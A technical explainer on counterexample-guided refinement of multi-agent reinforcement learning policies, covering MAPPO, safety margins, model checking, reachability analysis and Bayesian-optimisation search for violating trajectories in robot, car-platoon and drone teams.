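# Counterexample-guided refinement of multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

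## Teams of learning agents, safety specifications and counterexamples

Counterexample-guided refinement repairs the behaviour of agents trained by trial and reward. An engineer states a safety rule precisely, searches for situations in which the trained agents break it, and trains them further on those situations. Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey extended the method to teams of agents in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), applying it to two walking robots carrying a package, a platoon of three cars, and a robotic ant whose legs each count as an agent. The method's value depends on how many violations remain and how much task performance the agents lose.

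### Policies, returns and critics

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards, which Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli write as E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at time t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The total an agent collects over one episode is its return. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher expected return.

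Goodall and colleagues use a small Pac-Man game as their running example. The game gives a reward of +100 for collecting the food and −1 otherwise. The safety property is to avoid the ghost, but the reward has no term for that. They therefore treat safe learning as the problem of finding an optimal policy that also satisfies a stated specification.

Training usually involves a second network, the critic, which estimates the future return from a given state. The advantage of an action is the return that followed it minus the critic's estimate. If the critic's estimate for a state is 10 and the agent collects 12 after braking, braking has an advantage of +2, and training makes it more probable in that state. Actions with a negative advantage become less probable. Without subtracting the estimate, a poor action in an easy state could look better than a good action in a hard one.

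### MAPPO and the shared network

In a cooperative team, several agents pursue a common goal, and each chooses its action using only its own observation. The rear car of a platoon, for example, may measure the gap ahead but have no access to the lead car's sensor readings. The next state depends on all the agents' actions, so whether braking late causes a crash may depend on what a neighbouring car does.

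Most of the work on teams discussed here builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training method that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent first gathers data with its current policy. Training then compares the new policy with the old one through the probability ratio

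λ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o),

where a is the action taken and o the observation. A ratio of 1.5 means that the new policy picks this action half as often again as the old one did. Training maximises the clipped objective

L = E[ min( λ · A, clip(λ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ],

in which A is the advantage, E is the average over the collected data, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest bound. With ε = 0.2 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

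Suppose an action had probability 0.20 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 0.24 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing, because the ratio has reached 1.2. If an update has mistakenly made an action with advantage −1 more probable, with a ratio of 1.5, the clipped term is −1.2 and the unclipped term is −1.5. The objective uses the minimum, −1.5, which still improves as the action's probability falls, so training can reverse the mistake. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not strictly limit how far the policy moves, especially in states that the data do not cover.

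Multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, applies this objective to teams. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) give the critic information about the whole environment, while each policy receives only its own agent's observation. The critic is used only during training, so the agents don't need this extra information in operation. Yu and colleagues use the name "independent PPO" for the variant whose critic receives only local information, and found both variants competitive with more specialised methods on most of their benchmarks. Gangopadhyay and colleagues call their algorithm MAPPO but write the critic as a function of one agent's local state, which is closer to what Yu and colleagues call independent PPO.

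When all agents have the same kinds of observation and action, Yu and colleagues use parameter sharing, which means training one policy network and one critic for the whole team. Each agent feeds its own observation into the policy network, so two agents can still act differently at the same moment. Sharing lets the network learn from every agent's experience. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026) uses a single policy for all its freight hubs for this reason, and adds a hub identity to the observation so that the network can distinguish between them.

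*Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) gives the update to a shared policy as a sum over all agents and time steps, applied to one set of weights. A correction meant for the rear car therefore also changes the policy of the middle and lead cars. This helps if they were about to make the same mistake, but does damage if they need to respond differently to a similar observation.

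Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, measured both effects in two simple games, one rewarding agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same one. With 16 agents in the first game, separate networks scored 0.64 on average and a shared network with agent identities scored 0.13. In the second, separate networks scored 0.07, the shared network with identities 0.55, and a shared network without them a perfect 1.00. They traced the shared network's low score in the first game to conflicting gradients, meaning that the weight changes that would improve one agent partly opposed those that would improve another. These experiments trained policies from scratch, so they show the mechanism but not how strongly it acts in a short repair. Gangopadhyay and colleagues do name it as one reason the earlier single-agent procedure could not simply be reused for teams.

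### Specifications and the safety margin

A safety specification is a precise condition that every state or trajectory must satisfy, a trajectory being the sequence of states and actions in one run. Gangopadhyay and colleagues divide specifications by the number of agents they concern, and their platoon supplies an example of each:

- A **local** specification concerns one agent. Each car must stay within 0.5 of its planned path.
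- A **mutual** specification concerns a pair of agents. No two cars may collide.
- A **global** specification concerns the whole team. If all the cars are at a safe distance from one another, the platoon must be moving.

The last condition rules out policies that stay safe only by keeping every car still. A trajectory that breaks a condition of any of the three kinds is a counterexample, or failure trajectory. In practice, breaking one kind of condition can lead to breaking another, since a walking robot that falls over may bring down the package the whole team is carrying.

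To search for violations or train against them, one needs to know how close a trajectory came to breaking the rule, which a bare yes or no does not reveal. The safety margin φ supplies this. For a minimum gap of 5 metres between two cars, φ is the actual gap minus 5: positive when the cars are far enough apart, negative when they are too close. Margins for compound rules follow from simple ones:

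- not: φ(not P) = −φ(P)
- and: φ(P and Q) = min(φ(P), φ(Q))
- or: φ(P or Q) = max(φ(P), φ(Q))

A rule that must hold at all times is equivalent to its conditions at each time step joined by "and", so its margin is the smallest margin at any time step, as *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) sets out. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, and researchers who use it call the margin "robustness".

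For example, a lead car travels at a steady 11 metres per second with a faster car behind it. The gap must always be at least 5 metres, and the rear car must never exceed 15 metres per second.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Rear speed (m/s) | Gap margin | Speed margin | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | −1 | 7 | −1 |
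| 4 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The lowest value in the last column is −1, which means the cars came one metre too close, so the trajectory is a counterexample. A weaker rule might allow a short gap whenever the rear car is travelling at 10 metres per second or less. Its margin at each step is the larger of the gap margin and 10 minus the speed, which gives 7, 4, 1, 2 and 2. The minimum is 1, so the same trajectory satisfies the weaker rule.

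A positive margin implies that the trajectory satisfies the specification, and a negative margin implies that it violates it. This property is called soundness, and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states it as a theorem. The size of the margin is harder to interpret because it depends on the units. The table compares metres with metres per second, and measuring speed in kilometres per hour would raise the smaller value in the first two rows from 1 to 3.6 without any change in the driving. A margin of exactly 0 is also a problem. By the rules above, a stationary platoon with safe gaps has this margin on the global specification. Gangopadhyay and colleagues count only negative values as unsafe, so the standstill that the rule was meant to exclude would pass. Such margins are nonetheless typical, according to Khandait et al. (2025) in *ARCH-COMP 2025*,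 a report on a competition between tools that search for violations.

### Why a high return does not prevent violations

Agents can sometimes earn more reward by violating a safety specification. Gangopadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which two agents earn 10 for reaching a goal, lose 3 on a burning tile, lose 1 for each move and lose 2 for each step spent waiting. No safe route leads to the goal from one corner of the grid. A policy trained only for reward sends both agents through the fire because the reward for reaching the goal exceeds the penalty for burning. The rewards listed for this grid contain no term for collisions, although the second specification forbids them.

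Even a heavily penalised failure can survive training if it is rare. Suppose a team earns 100 in every episode except one in 10,000, when it crashes and earns nothing. Its average return is 99.99. Removing the crash would raise the average by only 0.01, far less than the noise of training. Ordinary testing would probably miss the crash too, since a thousand random episodes would contain no crash about 90 per cent of the time. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warned that standard evaluation is highly inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety.

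Conditions also change after training. A platoon that trained with evenly spaced cars may meet a different starting gap or speed, and its network then has to act on observations that it seldom or never received in training. Gangopadhyay and colleagues give this as their main motive. They also call an optimised policy safe in its training environment, but their own burning tile example shows that this claim is too strong.

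### From program verification to learned policies

The idea of learning from counterexamples in a loop comes from program verification, where Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues published *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* in 2000. They credit an earlier technique by Kurshan as the first to use counterexamples in this way. A hardware design has too many states for a checker to visit one by one, so they use an abstract model that merges many states into one. The abstract model allows everything the original can do, plus some things it cannot. A specification that holds in the abstract model therefore also holds in the original, but a counterexample found in the abstract model may be spurious, a product of the merging.

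A traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow illustrates the algorithm. Merging green and yellow into a single state, "go", lets the abstract light stay at "go" forever, which seems to refute the claim that the light always returns to red. The real light cannot do this, so the algorithm splits the merged state just enough to remove the false counterexample, then checks again. If a counterexample is real, the algorithm reports it and stops. On a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which two existing checkers could not handle, the algorithm found a subtle error after three refinements.

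Clarke and colleagues refine the model and leave the program unchanged. Policy refinement does the reverse, using a real counterexample to change the policy. Zhou and Li did this for a single agent in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), although they say they were inspired by a related technique, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which generates a program by proposing candidates and using their failures to guide later ones.

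In apprenticeship learning, the agent infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and then learns a policy for it. Zhou and Li showed that this can produce an unsafe policy in a grid of 64 cells, where a fifth of moves went astray at random. None of the 10,000 demonstrations entered the unsafe region, so the agent had no evidence that it was dangerous. The learned policy had an 82.6 per cent chance of entering the region within 64 steps, compared with 24.6 per cent for the expert's own policy.

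Zhou and Li's remedy alternates between a verifier and a learner. The verifier calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state. If it exceeds a chosen limit, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is a set of paths whose combined probability is too high. The learner then searches for a reward function whose policy stays close to the expert and far from the counterexamples, and each failed check increases the weight given to safety. The grid policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state was 19.0 per cent with a limit of 20 per cent, and 4.2 per cent with a limit of 5 per cent. They prove that, given a safe starting policy, the procedure always ends with a policy that meets the limit and is at least as close to the expert as the starting one.

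The price shows in their second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps:

| Policy | Probability of an unsafe state | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall. Tightening the limit from 30 to 10 per cent did not reduce balancing time, but tightening it further to 5 per cent reduced it considerably. The probabilities come from a model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, so the proof applies to the real cart only to the extent that the model matches it.

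For a team trained by reinforcement learning, the loop has four steps.

1. **Verify or test.** A verifier tries to prove that no trajectory within stated limits breaks the specification, or a search runs simulations and looks for a negative margin.
2. **Collect.** The engineer keeps the violating trajectories and discards any that the real system could not produce.
3. **Retrain.** Training continues from the existing policy, on the collected trajectories, with as little change to other behaviour as possible. The 2023 algorithm does this with targeted updates to the shared network, whereas a runtime shield would leave the policy alone and replace its unsafe actions during operation.
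4. **Check again.** The first step is repeated on the new policy, over more than the old counterexamples, because a correction in a shared network can create a failure in another agent.

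## Formal verification of a team's policy

Model checking, the central technique for proving a policy safe, explores every possible execution of a model of the system. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that it either confirms that all executions satisfy the specification or returns a trace that violates it, which retraining needs. Falsification looks only for a violating trace, so an unsuccessful search does not prove the policy safe. Gangopadhyay and colleagues use falsification, searching simulations with Bayesian optimisation. Proof is the stronger result, but exact calculation usually takes too much computation for neural networks. Practical verifiers therefore approximate, and sometimes cannot determine whether a policy meets the specification.

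### Checking a single decision

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish checks on a single decision from checks on whole trajectories. A step-wise check determines whether a network f maps any input in a set X to an output in an unsafe set Y. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. X contains the sensor readings for that situation, plus or minus some noise, and Y contains the outputs that make the robot drive forward. The check doesn't involve the environment, so engineers can use general tools for checking neural networks.

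One approach is to encode the network and the violation as logical constraints and pass them to a solver. Any solution is an input on which the network picks a bad action. The problem is NP-hard, and worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of nonlinear units in the network.

The alternative is to push the whole set X through the network layer by layer, keeping only upper and lower bounds on each unit. Suppose a small network has one input x between 0 and 2 and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1). Its output is an acceleration, h₁ − h₂, and values above 1.5 are unsafe. The true output never exceeds 1. Bounding the two units separately, however, gives a range of −1 to 2, which includes unsafe values. An output of 2 would require x = 2 in the first unit and x ≤ 1 in the second, and no input satisfies both. Verifiers deal with this by branch and bound,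 which splits the input range and recalculates:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | undecided |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | safe |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | undecided |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | safe |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | safe |

The three safe ranges cover every input value, which completes the proof. A real policy has many inputs, and the number of splits can grow exponentially.

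For retraining, knowing all the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs is more useful than knowing just one. Enumeration methods try to find every such input in X. This is harder still, and the figures that Marzari and colleagues report, all for single networks, show how demanding exact enumeration is. Their tasks include VCAS, which involves aircraft collision avoidance, and Dubin's rejoin, in which an aircraft joins up with a leader.

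| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

PREMAP uses bounds, while RF-ProVe adds sampling and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. On VCAS, covering nine tenths of the unsafe region instead of all of it cut the running time from almost two hours to under a second. On LunarLander, both methods missed about a quarter of the unsafe region, so a policy retrained on their output could still have failures that neither method found.

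### Checking whole trajectories

A policy can pass every step-wise check and still cause a collision. Suppose the rule is to brake whenever the gap ahead is under 20 metres, and a verifier proves that the network always does so, at 3 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. If a stationary car is 20 metres ahead, the moving car will hit it even though each of its decisions obeys the rule.

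A multi-step check covers the closed loop, in which the policy's action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. It determines whether any trajectory from a given set of starting states can reach an unsafe state, which requires a model of the environment as well as the network. Reachability tools calculate the set of states possible after one step, feed that set back in, and repeat. Because each step begins from a set that is already too large, the excess accumulates over time. To check rules about the order of events, model checkers must combine the environment with an automaton that tracks how much of the rule the trajectory has fulfilled, and the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

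Only three of the tools in the survey's table are multi-step. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for such methods, so there are no multi-step runtimes to compare with those above.

### Spurious counterexamples

The apparent output of 2 in the small network was a spurious counterexample, like the one produced by Clarke and colleagues' merged traffic light. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) gives another example, using a pair of drones with no learned policy. Each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach over the next few seconds, and an overlap between two boxes raises an alarm. The two drones' boxes overlapped with 0.001 seconds of computing time, but not with 0.05 seconds from the same starting states.

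Verifying policies with memory can also produce spurious counterexamples. Many agents that see only part of their environment use recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. A verifier that puts simple bounds on the hidden state will include values that no actual history could produce. Marzari and colleagues point out that existing abstractions have no test for distinguishing reachable hidden states from unreachable ones.

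An engineer can replay a reported trajectory in the simulator. If the violation occurs there, the counterexample is real, insofar as the simulator matches the real system. If it does not occur, the counterexample is spurious, and the model needs refining at the point where its trajectory diverges from the simulator's. An overlap between reachable sets is harder to test because it doesn't identify a single trajectory. The engineer has to sample starting states, which can miss a real failure. Retraining on a spurious counterexample can lower task reward by discouraging actions that were never dangerous.

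### Model checking a team

The number of joint states is the main obstacle to verifying a team's policy. If each of n agents can be in k states, the team can have up to kⁿ joint states. Three cars with 1,000 states each can have up to a billion joint states, and a fourth car raises that to a trillion.

*An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) studies a game in which agents collect flags in a building and try to reach the exit without being caught on camera. The game has about 15,000 states with one agent and about 820 million with three, so the method checks a smaller abstract game instead. The algorithm first groups all states that carry the same labels, such as the flags collected so far. It then splits any group in which one state has a transition that another state cannot match, and repeats this until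 no such group remains.

The abstract game and the original provably satisfy the same formulas in a restricted probabilistic logic. The logic can express "the probability that agent 2 is ever caught is below 0.3". It has no operator for "at the next step" or "within ten steps", so the proof does not cover properties with deadlines.

El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 joint plans for three agents in the abstract game and checked them with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. One plan met all the limits. They then trained networks to follow it, using a shield that blocked any action outside the plan. Storm calculated a 0.297 probability that agent 2 would be caught, while the trained team's measured rate was 0.118. A lower rate is to be expected because the abstract game for safety used the highest detection probability at every camera. The probability of all three agents reaching the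 exit was 0.839 in the model and 0.838 in the tests.

The guarantee covers the plan and the shielded training. The shield was off during the final tests, so the evidence about the networks themselves comes from 10,000 test episodes per training run. The method also doesn't help with an existing team, because it chooses the plan before training the networks.

Gross (2025) checks trained networks directly in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*. The method starts at the initial state, queries the network of the agent whose turn it is, and adds to the model only the states that the chosen action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state.

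Checking only the states that a trained team can reach can greatly reduce the size of the model. In a simple betting game, the full model could be checked for at most 23 agents, when it had 100,663,296 states. With 100 agents, the part that the trained team could reach had 100 states, and the check took about five minutes. In another game, three agents collected coins on a 4 by 4 grid and were supposed to avoid one another. Their reachable model had 199 states, and Storm calculated a collision probability of 0.36 in 47 seconds.

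These small models depend on two simplifications. First, agents move in turn. If they acted simultaneously and each had five possible actions, one state could have up to 125 joint actions with three agents and nearly ten million with ten. Second, Gross models only each network's most likely action, whereas PPO normally trains policies that sample actions from the probabilities they output.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, which deals with single agents, Gross and Spieker (2024) measured how much risk can be missed by modelling only a policy's likeliest actions. Their fuller model includes every action the policy might take and multiplies the probability of each action by the probabilities of its outcomes. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to state B with probability 0.2, that route to B has a probability of 0.06.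 In a climbing game with falling objects, the collision probability was 0.0 in the model with only the likeliest actions, but 1.0 for the policy as trained. The property had no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step could make an eventual collision certain. The fuller model had five times as many states and took 22 minutes instead of two and a half.

### Reachable sets for pairs of agents

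Model checkers need a finite number of states, but cars and drones have continuous positions and speeds. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) instead calculates reachable sets for agents that each run their own network.

The obvious method, which calculates forwards from the starting position using convex sets, can report a possible collision even when every simulated run is safe. An agent approaching an obstacle may pass on the left or on the right. A convex set, meaning one without dents or holes, that contains both routes must also contain the space between them, where the obstacle is.

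Dong and colleagues work backwards from collisions. They describe each pair of agents by the position of one relative to the other, and define the collision set C as all relative positions that are too close. They then look for P, the set of relative positions from which the agents' policy networks would bring the pair into C one step later. Finding P exactly takes too much computation, so they enclose it in a polygon. Each side of the polygon comes from an optimisation problem that contains both networks and both agents' equations of motion.

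If the polygon P lies entirely inside C, a pair that starts outside C is safe at all future times. Such a pair is also outside P, so it will still be outside C after the next step, and the same argument applies to every later step. The proof allows for bounded errors in the agents' position measurements.

This method was applied to two agents whose networks imitate a hand-designed rule for avoiding collisions. The networks reproduced the rule closely, but the pair failed the check because the two could collide when the second agent was below and to the right of the first. Two million simulated samples confirmed that real collisions occurred inside the reported region. That region was larger than the sampled one, and some of the difference may be spurious. The calculation took 11 seconds. The polygon is also useful when the proof fails, because agents can test during operation whether their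 current positions fall inside it, which took about 1.4 milliseconds.

For larger teams, Dong and colleagues check every pair of agents separately. A team of ten has 45 pairs, and each took up to 322 seconds to check, so checking them one at a time on one computer would take up to about four hours. These agents had not been trained to avoid one another, so the experiment measures how long checking takes but does not give an example of a safe team of ten. In all the experiments, the networks learned by imitation rather than from reward, and the agents had simple linear dynamics.

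Checking every pair of agents is enough to verify that a team avoids collisions, because a team is free of collisions exactly when every pair is. A global specification such as "the platoon must be moving" cannot be split into pairs this way.

### Proofs about a decision tree

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) replace the networks with decision trees, which are easier to verify. A decision tree picks an action by a series of yes-or-no tests on its input, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance. Their drones move on a 20 by 20 grid, send one another messages from a vocabulary of 128 and try to capture three targets. The drones were trained with a version of MAPPO that has memory.

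To build the trees, Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions by the networks and fitted one tree for each drone. Trees that used the raw observations agreed with the networks on 78.2 per cent of new decisions. Adding hand-designed inputs, such as distances to neighbours and the messages received, raised agreement to 97.9 per cent for a team of five. A translator then turned the trees into a model for PRISM, another probabilistic model checker.

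PRISM checks two drones at a time and represents their neighbours with a statistical model that Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. The probability of any collision in the team is at most the sum of the collision probabilities for all pairs.

| Drones | Agreement with networks | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.2% | 142,000 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 97.9% | 1.28 million | 52 minutes |
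| 7 | 96.8% | 9.87 million | 3 hours 46 minutes |

For five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 specifications, including all five on safety. Their collision probability was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. One of the two specifications they failed was for the task itself, which required a 50 per cent probability of capturing all the targets in time. The trees reached 43.8 per cent.

The networks will control the drones, though, not the trees. Farooq and Iqbal prove that if a tree has collision probability p and disagrees with its network on a fraction ε of decisions, the network's collision probability over H steps is at most p + H × ε. With p = 0.003, H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound is about 4.2. They acknowledge that this rules out nothing, since no probability can exceed 1. The bound would fall below the 1 per cent limit only if the tree and network disagreed less than about once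 in 28,600 decisions.

The case for the networks therefore rests on simulation. In 10,000 episodes, the networks had a collision rate of 0.2 per cent, close to the trees' 0.3 per cent. This is good evidence, but the simulations could have been run without the trees. The trees add a readable set of rules and a way to trace which decisions lead to collisions. Any such trace would need to be replayed with the original networks before retraining, because a tree and its network may differ on one of the decisions in it.

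Even the result for the trees is less secure than it looks. Farooq and Iqbal put the error from the neighbour model at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. A team of seven has 21 pairs, so the worst case is 1.68 points. Adding this to their collision estimate of 0.41 per cent gives 2.09 per cent, more than twice the limit, although they write that the total stays well below it. Adding up pairs also becomes less useful as teams grow. By their figures, ten drones with a collision probability of only 0.03 per cent per pair would have a bound of 1.35 per cent and fail the check.

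### Checking agents one by one

Checking agents individually would avoid the joint state space. Marzari and colleagues propose a per-agent definition for cooperative teams, in which the team violates its specification if at least one agent can reach a hidden state where its network, given its own observation, produces an output in the unsafe set Y. They say that the checks can run in parallel and that the worst agent determines the team's safety.

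Two cars approach a junction from different roads, with a building between them. Each must wait if the junction is occupied and may go if it is clear. A verifier examines each car's network separately and proves that the car never enters an occupied junction. Even so, both cars can enter at once if they arrive together when the junction is empty.

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | safe, but no progress | safe |
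| **A goes** | safe | collision |

Each car's policy satisfies its own specification, because "go" is acceptable for A and for B individually and unsafe only when both choose it. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices, not from an agent's inability to act well in isolation. Under the agent-wise definition, the unsafe set Y contains outputs of one network, so it cannot express a condition on the outputs of two networks together. The verifier therefore reports that the team is safe and supplies no counterexample for retraining.

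A stricter rule that lets each car go only when that is safe whatever the other car does would prevent the collision, but both cars would then wait at the junction forever. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyses a game with the same structure, in which the team earns most when one particular agent goes and the other waits. Strict individual rules exclude that outcome along with the crash.

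Marzari and colleagues leave open the question "when is agent-wise verification sufficient to guarantee team-level safety?" Adalat and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that the individual rules together logically imply the team's rule. The junction rules do not meet this condition, but a different pair does if crossing takes one time step: A may enter only on even-numbered steps, and B only on odd ones. A verifier can check each rule on one network, no collision is possible if both hold, and both cars get across with a short wait.

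Often one agent is safe only because another follows a certain rule. Assume-guarantee reasoning handles such cases by proving that an agent follows its own rule, assuming that certain others follow theirs. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), which uses a platoon of cars as its example, orders these proofs so that each relies only on rules already proved to hold. This ordering cannot represent two agents that depend on each other. Adalat and colleagues allow mutual dependence by certifying all the rules at once, which prevents a circular argument in which A is safe because B yields and B yields because A is safe. Both methods construct shields rather than verify trained networks, but the same logic would apply to a verifier. It still requires a suitable set of rules, which Adalat and colleagues search for among a finite collection of candidates.

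## Searching simulations for violating trajectories

Many teams have too many states for a verifier to prove that they meet a specification. Engineers can still collect counterexamples by running the trained team in a simulator from different starting conditions and keeping every run in which the safety margin falls below zero. Random starts seldom lead to rare failures, so engineers use search methods to predict which starts are likely to be dangerous.

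### Bayesian optimisation

In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) searched for failures in single agents using Bayesian optimization, a method designed for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. Gangopadhyay and colleagues later applied the same search to teams of agents.

The engineer first lists the conditions that may vary after training, with a range for each. For a cart balancing a pole, these were the starting position and motion of the cart and pole, the mass, the length of the pole (0.4 to 0.6) and the force of each push (8 to 12). For the team of two walking robots, the six conditions were each robot's body angle, horizontal speed and vertical speed. The engineer then searches for the values that minimise the lowest safety margin in the resulting run.

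Computing each value of this function requires a simulation, so the search predicts values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a standard deviation for the margin at every untried start. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta begin with a mean of 0 everywhere and assume that the margins at two starts a distance d apart have a correlation of e^(−d²). Suppose the only run so far had a margin of 0.8. At a distance of 0.5 from that start, the correlation is 0.78, so the predicted mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.63. At a distance of 2, the correlation is 0.02, the mean is almost back to 0 and the standard deviation is 1.00, so the run provides almost no information there.

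The search picks the next start by its expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a run from that start would lower the lowest margin found so far, counting a run that does not lower it as zero. If b is the lowest margin so far, and m and s are the predicted mean and deviation at a candidate start, then

EI = (b − m) · N(z) + s · n(z), with z = (b − m) / s,

where N is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and n is its density. Suppose b is 0.4 and there are two candidates:

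| Candidate | Mean | Deviation | z | N(z) | n(z) | Expected improvement | Chance of a negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 7% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 23% |

Candidate A has the lower predicted margin, but the search runs B, whose margin is much less certain. The last column shows that B is also the better choice for finding a violation. After the run, the search adds the result to the model and chooses again.

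A specification often combines several conditions, called predicates, such as limits on the cart's position and momentum. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta fit a separate Gaussian process to each predicate because earlier work on testing controllers had found more counterexamples that way than with a single process. One likely reason is that the smaller of two smooth margins has a kink where they cross, which a smooth model fits badly.

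Ordinary Bayesian optimisation searches for one minimum, so it could keep returning to the same failure, but retraining needs many different ones. After each violation, the search therefore removes the failure region around the explored trajectory from the space of possible starts, which also excludes any different failures in that region. The search ends when it has covered the whole space or used up its budget, which was 200 runs in the 2021 study.

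With that budget, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta found an average of 174 failures for the cart and pole, 80 for a pendulum, 41 for a two-legged walker and 41 for a lunar lander, all in policies that had converged to a high reward. These counts don't measure how often the agents would fail in ordinary use, since the search was designed to find failures. They also don't show how much the Gaussian process helped, because the published tables give no count for random testing with the same budget. The pendulum's only condition was that its return stay above −300, so its 80 failures are all low returns. Some of the lander's failures, however, had returns above 200, in runs where the craft landed successfully but too far from the flags.

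For teams, the search found violations of all three kinds of specification:

| Team | Local | Mutual | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two walking robots | 133 | 12 | 11 |
| Platoon of three cars | 25 | 50 | 21 |
| Robotic ant | 115 | none tested | 70 |

Ten of the ant's violations began in what Gangopadhyay and colleagues call irrecoverable states, where the specification is already broken at the start, so no policy could have avoided them. The number of counterexamples therefore depends on both the policy and the ranges chosen for the starting conditions.

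### How a wrongly written margin misleads the search

Bayesian optimisation searches for trajectories with the lowest margin, so an error in the margin produces false counterexamples. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's own illustration contains such an error. Their rule for the lunar lander is that its angle must be at least −0.5 whenever its height is below 5, so a violation requires both a height below 5 and an angle below −0.5. They add "height − 5" to "angle + 0.5" and treat a negative sum as a violation, but the sum can be negative when only one of these conditions holds.

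The correct value under the rules for combining margins is the larger of the two terms, because the lander is safe if either term is positive.

| Height | Angle | Rule | Sum | Larger term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | broken | −4.3 | −0.3 |
| 5.2 | −0.8 | holds | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | holds | −3.5 | 0.5 |

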